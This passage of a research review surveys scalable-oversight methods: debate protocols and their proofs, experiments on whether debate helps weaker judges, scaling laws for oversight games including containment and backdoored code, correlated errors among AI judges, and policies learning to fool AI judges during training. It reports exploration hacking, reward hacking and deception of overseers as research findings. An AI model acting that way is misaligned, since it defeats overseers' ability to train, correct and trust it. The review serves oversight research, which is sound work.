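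This version works well only if small shifts in opinion have small effects on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human answers needed grows with K², and in a process of T steps K can be as large as T, so the method saves work only when K is well below √T. The constants are also too large to be practical. With K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute, though the proof was meant to show how the number of answers grows, not to minimize it.

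A more basic limit is that the defender must write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, points out that a model may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts learned in training, while the argument that people could check is far too long to produce. The post therefore considers expanding only the disputed steps. If a model's reasoning has 10,000 steps and each takes 10,000 human-readable steps to justify, the full argument has 100 million steps. Writing out the model's own steps and expanding a single disputed one takes only 20,000.

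But this brings obfuscation back, because the defender can give 10,000 answers of which exactly one is wrong, without either side knowing which. The post suggests letting the opponent set a similar problem with a hidden solution. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two primes and challenge the defender to recover them. A defender who fails has no good reason to be confident about the original number either. According to the post, this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

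### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the following rules:

1. The defender, or prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The opponent, or estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The defender picks a subclaim whose estimate is supposedly wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
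4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

The defender earns a reward for correctly predicting how the opponent's new estimates, or the final human verdict, will contradict the earlier estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so a consistently honest defender can make up for earlier losses when the opponent's errors are exposed.

Suppose a defender splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The opponent says one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the defender picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the defender does this again, the next estimate is off by about one point. The defender can't exploit such small errors, so it gains almost nothing.

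The opponent can also use the same estimates against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the opponent can still claim that one is false and again be off by only 10 points on each. The protocol can't distinguish the correct argument from the flawed one, so it rejects both.

An honest defender therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. An argument whose conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be right has ρ = 10. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Li, Xun and Chen found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

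False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. In training, a policy would get little reward for a correct answer that it could support only with an unstable argument, so it would have an incentive to find a more stable one, if one exists. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) notes that one exists when the claims at the bottom of the argument have enough independent evidence. It leaves open how often that is the case and whether a judge can tell that pieces of evidence are independent.

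In the comments on that post, Beth Barnes praised the theory but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, which involve the kind of honest argument the protocol rejects. Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that the honest debaters in 2020 could have used more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed, and said most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

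The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the protocol may reach the wrong verdict on some of them. It also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. The opponent can beat any dishonest strategy, but may need a different response for each one. The opponent must also know roughly what the defender knows. Irving expects this to be true if both are copies of the same model, but not if the defender is stronger. The proven upper bound on the opponent's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

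### How many errors would reverse the conclusion

Li and colleagues removed several of these limits in October 2026 by having the opponent choose subclaims at random. Suppose a defender says that most of the 99 published papers on a statistical assumption support it, and names 66 that it says are correct and support the assumption. If the claim about most papers is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the defender must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of finding a lie.

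Now suppose the defender says only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie would reverse the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random might find it only one time in 50, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to rule it out.

Fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ, turns this difference into a number that applies to any way of combining subclaims. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

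ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

In the first case, it takes 17 errors among the 66 papers to reverse the conclusion. Each of those papers can have a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues round this to 4, which is exact when a third of the papers is an even number. In the second case, an error in any one of the 50 papers can reverse the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If a conclusion depends on all n steps, ρ is n.

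The opponent uses the same weights to search, picking subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the weights of the false subclaims sum to at least 1, so the opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

The debate applies this rule at every level. If the defender's split has a ρ above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim, the defender splits it in turn, and a person judges the last one. With d levels, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least

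1 ÷ ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this probability is 1 in 1,024. To have a 95% chance of catching the lie, the debaters must repeat the process about 3,070 times, drawing afresh each time. A full check of five levels, with each claim split into 99 subclaims, would instead have to cover 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. If every split were as close as 50 to 49, one run would find the lie as rarely as once in 312.5 million, and 95% confidence would take over 900 million runs.

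An honest defender always wins if it can answer every subclaim and has a suitable split at each level. With enough runs, an honest opponent almost always beats a false claim, whatever the defender does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice however the other side plays. This holds for each individual question, and Li and colleagues expect it to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

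| Protocol | Problems it covers | What the opponent must do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Any problem in PSPACE | Identify the false subclaim, with unlimited computing power | The honest side wins if it plays perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Answers with a full argument that people could check | Check the written steps and point to a wrong one | The honest side wins on every question, or at least 60% of the time with noisy verdicts |
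| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Answers with a stable argument whose parts the defender can settle | Give estimates that the defender can't exploit | Almost all answers are correct at a Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | The same as prover-estimator debate | Measure ρ and pick subclaims at random | Honesty is a dominant strategy on every question |

The opponent in the 2026 protocol is more like an auditor than a debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without an opponent in some cases, including when a small share of wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low ρ, though the single-debater method also requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance.

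Li and colleagues' method assumes that everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the subclaims, and that people can easily verify that the rule suits each split. An overseer can easily count papers, for example, but may not know whether a majority of papers is good evidence.

### The cost of delicate arguments

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a procedure that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least

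(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgements. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is about 922, compared with the 3,070 or so that the protocol uses. The total includes the opponent's predictions of human verdicts as well as verdicts that people actually give. An opponent could do most of the searching and call on a person only after finding a flaw, but something has to do the search.

This is a problem for long chains of delicate judgements. If a conclusion needs all of 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024. Rearranging the argument doesn't reduce ρ overall. Splitting the chain in half ten times gives ρ = 2 at each level, and multiplying the levels gives 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024. Extra evidence at the top doesn't help either if each piece rests on an equally delicate chain. Suppose a defender presents five analyses with 1,000 essential steps each, and says that all five support a conclusion that needs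 only three. At least three analyses must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, so ρ is 5/3 at the top level. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about 1,667, compared with 1,000 for a single analysis.

However, an argument can have a few essential steps without requiring too many runs. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one. For example, a debater may restate the question before presenting several pieces of evidence, and a mistake in the restatement ruins everything that follows. In the example of the 66 papers, adding one such step raises ρ from about 4 to about 5. Adding one at each of the five levels roughly triples the number of runs. If most of the steps are essential, the number of runs becomes impractical.

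The lower bound describes the worst case, in which the opponent has no information about where the error is. In the survey analysis, a random search through 3,000 lines of code might take thousands of attempts to find the line that deleted 1,200 workers' records. An experienced opponent would probably check for deleted records first. The theorem allows for this, but it means no protocol can guarantee that the opponent will find the error so quickly on every problem. It also assumes that all the final questions are different, and that the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts or predicting them. Li and colleagues think progress may require relaxing this last assumption, although nobody can read the "code" behind human judgement as one can read a program.

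A result from February 2026 may seem to contradict the lower bound. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For a computation made up of s logic gates, they prove that this number is at most

log₂ s + 3

The defender writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of s gates, and the opponent writes down the address of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits in total. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must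 read grows only in proportion to log n.

The two results measure different kinds of work. Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads. It assumes all-powerful debaters, who can write out and search a trillion gates effortlessly, and a judge who follows a fixed rule that both debaters know. Li and colleagues include the opponent's search and treat human judgement as something the debaters can't look inside. In the five-level example, 34 bits are enough to identify any of the 9.5 billion final claims, but finding a false one can still take about a thousand checks. Debate can therefore save the judge a great deal of time even when the search takes a lot of work.

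### Mistaken judges, graded evidence and training

All of these proofs take human verdicts as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who can make mistakes while checking a model's claim. It shows that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to fail.

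Even rare mistakes by the judge matter when a protocol needs thousands of runs. Suppose a true claim goes through 3,070 runs and fails if the judge wrongly rejects the final subclaim in any of them. If the judge makes this mistake once in 1,000 verdicts, and the mistakes are independent, the claim has less than a 5% chance of passing. Asking several people to review each rejection would correct most random mistakes, with some extra work.

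A shared bias is harder to correct. If most judges believe that analysts may always delete records with missing earnings, the defender in the survey analysis wins even when the opponent finds the right line of code. A dishonest defender could learn to steer debates towards questions that people get wrong. UK AISI proposes assuming that people are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions. A protocol would then test whether errors on that many questions could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The protocol would still require an upper limit on how often people are wrong.

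The theorems also apply only to subclaims that are true or false. The 2023 protocol allows people to disagree about a verdict, and the 2025 protocol lets the opponent express uncertainty, but both still combine yes-or-no answers. With the ten papers that shared a theory, the difficulty was combining their results into one probability of scheming. A defender could turn this into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is below 1%, but someone would still have to find a valid rule for combining the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks the structure of Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives.

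Finally, training may fail to find the honest strategy. UK AISI notes that the standard guarantees from learning theory apply to simpler systems than neural networks. It also warns of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good strategy for the opponent exists, but it builds that strategy from the correct answers, which nobody would have in a real training run.

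The reward may also be too weak to learn from. In the five-level example, an honest defender wins every run, but a liar may win 1,023 out of 1,024. If each run gave a separate reward, an honest defender would earn only about 0.1% more on average than a liar, and random variation could easily hide the difference. Developers could base each reward on thousands of runs, which would make training far more expensive, or they could look for arguments with fewer levels and a lower ρ.

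Prover-estimator debate offers a way to tell whether training has worked. If the defender can't support its answers with stable arguments that it understands, its average reward should settle below a known threshold once the opponent has learned to play well. Developers can measure that reward without knowing the correct answers. They would still rely on the judge, because a defender that had learned to exploit a shared human bias could also score above the threshold.

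## Whether criticism and debate help a weaker judge

The proofs about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge rules correctly on the point in dispute. Experimenters can test both assumptions by giving a judge questions with known answers, adding arguments from stronger models, and counting how often the judge is right. The experiments below didn't use the judge's verdicts to train a model. They test a minimum requirement for doing so, because a judge who isn't helped by arguments is unlikely to provide a good reward in training.

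Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Zhang and colleagues point out that chatbot users are normally in the same position as this judge, because they get one model's answer and have to decide whether to accept it. In most experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy it argues for the answer it considers correct.

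Early results were uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read and quote. People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided, while model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate again beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone when the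 judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting text that the judge could not read.

### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported 507 human judgements in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. No information was hidden from the judges, but they knew little about the topics. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Each judge first chose the statement that seemed right and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again.

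Asking people for their opinion before a debate shows whether the debate changed their minds or they already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues also had about half the participants start with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably reject the true statement that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them.

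| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Groups that talked after reading a debate did not become more accurate either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

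The gain from debate is real but easy to overrate. The debate group started at 41.3%, so participants who ignored the arguments and tossed a coin would have improved by almost nine points on average. Judging by the percentages, this group had 92 people, so its final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, a range that includes 50%. The consultancy group started higher and had less room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes people more accurate than chance. The weighted vote's 65.3% is more clearly above chance.

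Carro and colleagues also tested model judges. The table shows those that received no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
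| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, which left little room for improvement. Gemma, a small open model, fell to chance accuracy. Consultancy also did harm, significantly lowering Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

### What a 57.6% verdict is worth as a label

If a judge is right 57.6% of the time whichever statement is true, a correct answer earns the reward 57.6% of the time and a wrong one 42.4%, a gap of about 15 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. A policy could still learn from this because correct answers earn more on average, but the signal would be weak. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 115 such judges to be right 95% of the time.

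An average accuracy of 57.6% also doesn't show how many errors the judges share, and adding more votes would only reinforce shared errors. In the worst case, the judges would always be right on the same 57.6% of claims and always wrong on the other 42.4%, and training would teach the policy the wrong answer on those.

Filtering judgements by confidence is a partial remedy. When Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read debates and kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this left just 28% of the judgements. A developer could train on only these, but the policy would then get no feedback on the claims that people found hardest.

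### Models judging code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate improves model judges' verdicts on tasks whose solutions software can check. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. In both cases, the judge saw the whole problem and solution.

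They scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also examined transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had worked through the solution itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
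|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | None | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. The gains for the three successful pairings therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. At least on code, extra computing power does not fully explain the gains, because a second consultant did not close the gap.

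Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge must also check the critic's claims. If a critic says a program fails on a certain input, the judge should trace what the program does with that input. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges often summarised the criticism instead. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at classifying solutions, so the judges had little to gain from the criticism.

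All the strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but criticism from two of them didn't help, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving. A judge also doesn't need to be good at the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could use Pro's criticism well. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it isn't yet clear whether one matters more than the other.

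In the successful pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. This is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for it. Kenton and colleagues found the same tendency in 2024. Their judges were about equally likely to side with an open consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

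Later rounds of argument added little. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate. Once the critic had named a specific flaw, further argument rarely changed whether the judge checked it. Kenton and colleagues also saw no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

This seems to conflict with the theory of debate, in which each round narrows the dispute until a judge can settle it. But a critic can immediately point out the flaw in a short program or a grid puzzle, so disputes about these tasks don't need narrowing. Narrowing might be necessary when the dispute is over a week of an agent's work. Rebuttals might also matter more once models train on them, but neither experiment tested this.

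On the successful pairings, judges who read the criticism scored within three points of the critic. Debate raised the judge only to the critic's level, so the quality of the verdict depends on the quality of the critic. The evidence from real research is mixed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a comparison in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals for correct, important and well-supported criticisms. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review 48.2%, although GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. Finding known errors was much harder in a 2025 test on 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of the 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed, and at most 6.1% of the problems reported by any model matched a confirmed error.

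### How far the two experiments disagree

Two experiments found mixed results on whether debate helps weaker models judge. Carro and colleagues conclude that it helps people but not weaker models, although GPT-5.2 improved in their experiment. Elasky and colleagues report large gains for some weaker models, but two of their judges did not improve. Both suggest that the failures occurred because debate helps little when the debaters know nothing useful that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues' larger models already knew most of the facts.

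The formats also differ. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to the false statement, so every judge heard a skilled case for a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with a correct solution, so its choice gave the judge evidence about whether the solution was correct. They warn that their two conditions don't transfer directly to debates with assigned sides. A judge of code can also test a criticism by working through it, whereas a judge of 1970s aviation policy can rely only on memory and plausibility.

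Researchers still disagree about whether models can stand in for people as judges. Neither experiment settles this, because Elasky and colleagues had no human judges, and Carro and colleagues asked about single facts that required no long reasoning. Neither experiment tested judges on anything like a long research project.

### When the gap in ability grows

A judge can also be too weak to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, did worse with debate than alone on questions where nothing was hidden from it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker judges on expert-level questions where two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. With debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random.

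Their alternative lets the two models change their answers. The models look for the premise or step on which they disagree, examine the evidence and try to agree, and the judge sees the result. Accuracy rose to 62.1%, and the benefit was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the models. But the models now do most of the judging, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly. If both models agree on a wrong answer, neither will point out the error to the judge.

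Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight fails as the gap widens. They treat it as a contest between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rate both players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating at a particular game is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

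The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. A model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as the game allows. The slope can differ between overseer and opponent.

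They fitted these lines for four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
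| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is the least impressive in the table after accounting for chance, because a judge who guesses wins half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, but debaters with more general ability did not get better at defeating them, presumably because each debater faced an equally able rival. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the opponent gained more from general ability than the overseer did.

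Those predictions already include the benefit of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Leike's plan to let each generation of models judge its successor has this shape. Every link must hold, so the chance that the chain succeeds is the product

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the overseer's chance at step i. More steps make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. As an illustration, suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides.

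| Steps | Success in an even game | Success if the game favours overseers by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain therefore helps only in a game where an overseer beats an opponent of equal ability, and even then too many steps reduce the chance of success. Developers would do better to look for games that favour the overseer than to lengthen the chain in one that doesn't. In a blog post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues note that success falls towards zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off at the 50% that guessing achieves.

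These numbers are rough. The models that the post lists span only 274 Arena points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data, and all of them are now far behind the frontier. The opponents were instructed to play a part, so they may behave differently from a model that learned to deceive its overseer. The product also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If a trusted model passes on a fault that its overseer missed, later steps may fail together.

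### When judge and critic make the same mistakes

Critics help only if they catch errors that the judge would miss, and models increasingly miss the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and found that errors overlapped most between accurate models and between models that share a developer or base architecture.

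*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used pairs of claims that can't both be true. If two overseers accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error, so shared errors can be detected without needing the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.25. Two models that each err on 20% of claims would both err on 4% of claims if their errors were independent, but on 8% with a correlation of 0.25.

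The researchers also trained probes, which read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text, but these did not remove the problem. Two probes accepted the same false claim in 9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for two text verdicts, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts. Combining models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still shared a blind spot.

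Even a different type of judge may not help catch errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since they were judged against human raters who sometimes disagreed or followed unstated conventions.

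In theory, debate works best if the opponent knows what the defender knows, as a copy of the same model would. But a copy also shares the defender's false beliefs and has no reason to challenge them. Experiments may also understate the problems that arise when the judge is very different from the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, since its judge and policy had similar architectures and training data.

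Carro and colleagues found that requiring three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because judges who were right went along with the majority or were persuaded to change their verdict. Discussion in panels of seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not fully explain the improvement.

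### Judging one claim at a time

When nobody can assess a whole piece of work, people may still be able to assess a specific criticism of it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a mathematics test on this idea. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 questions and tried to answer one another's. A critic could claim that an answer contained a particular error, such as a step with a counterexample, or left out something a reader would need to check the answer. An answer counted as correct if no such criticism succeeded.

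The critic and the defender could argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each. Other models then voted on whether the criticism was valid, and people with master's degrees or doctorates decided the cases where the vote was not unanimous. This took about 90 hours of human work for 2,464 answers. They had to decide only specific points, such as whether a counterexample refuted a lemma, and never had to certify a whole proof.

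Weak models were surprisingly good adjudicators. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with a single model, even GPT-3.5 produced almost the same ranking of the eight models. The models were also more reliable when critiquing answers than when writing them. With GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, each model answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, but its critiques of other models' answers agreed with GPT-5.4 between 88% and 96% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that finding errors in an answer can be much easier than writing a correct one.

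A ranking of models can tolerate more judging errors than a reward can, though, because errors on single answers can cancel out across hundreds of questions. A policy in training would earn the full reward for every wrong answer that its critics missed. Marro and colleagues estimated how often wrong answers survived criticism by checking whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall, and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the strongest models. The low rate for strong models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, since two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

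Surviving criticism is also weak evidence of correctness unless we know how often the critics would have found an error. Zhang and colleagues make this a condition of their proofs. Choosing at random what to check, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, guarantees a minimum chance of finding an error. A critic that decides what to check may search far more efficiently, but without this guarantee.

The method depends on being able to point to an error in a specific part of the work. Marro and colleagues expect this to be possible in mathematics and programming, but caution against applying the method to subjective or contested questions. The error in the survey analysis would meet this condition, but many disputes in a safety assessment would not.

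## Whether the feedback survives being trained against

The judges in the previous section assessed answers that nobody had optimised to score well with them. Training optimises a policy's answers to do that, so a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy once training begins. In 2026 several teams optimised models against AI judges on tasks with known answers, so they could see when the reward no longer reflected the quality of the work.

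### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, and a policy makes eight attempts at a problem it can't yet solve. All eight are wrong, and there is a 57% chance that the judge accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, training makes that attempt more likely and the other seven less likely. If it rejects all eight, the policy learns nothing from the problem. So anything the policy learns from this problem comes from the judge's mistakes, even though the judge is right about most of the attempts.

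These mistakes do wider damage when they follow a pattern. For example, a judge that overrates confident answers will reward confidence on one problem after another. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics, possibly because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each question needs different mathematics.

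Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect with small models on school arithmetic problems. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and had to reply yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters:

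| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Policy's accuracy, before | Policy's accuracy, after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| True answers | – | – | 61% | 65% |

The policy got better at satisfying every judge, but its accuracy did not measurably improve under any of them. The same training with true answers as the reward raised accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger test, so the method could have improved this policy if the reward had been right. (A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing measurable from true answers either.)

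Even the best judge in the table did badly, although before training it would have scored a correct answer above a wrong one 87% of the time. It later accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and within a family of models the larger judge held up better. A judge's lead over the policy seemed to matter less than the judge's own ability. The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead over its policy. If this holds more widely, developers can't protect a mediocre judge just by giving it a weaker policy to supervise. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to statistically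 separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead.

### Training with a critic

Debate might prevent this by rewarding a critic for exposing answers that would otherwise fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that judges are more accurate when debaters have trained against each other. It left open whether such training also improves a policy's answers, which is what developers want a reward to do.

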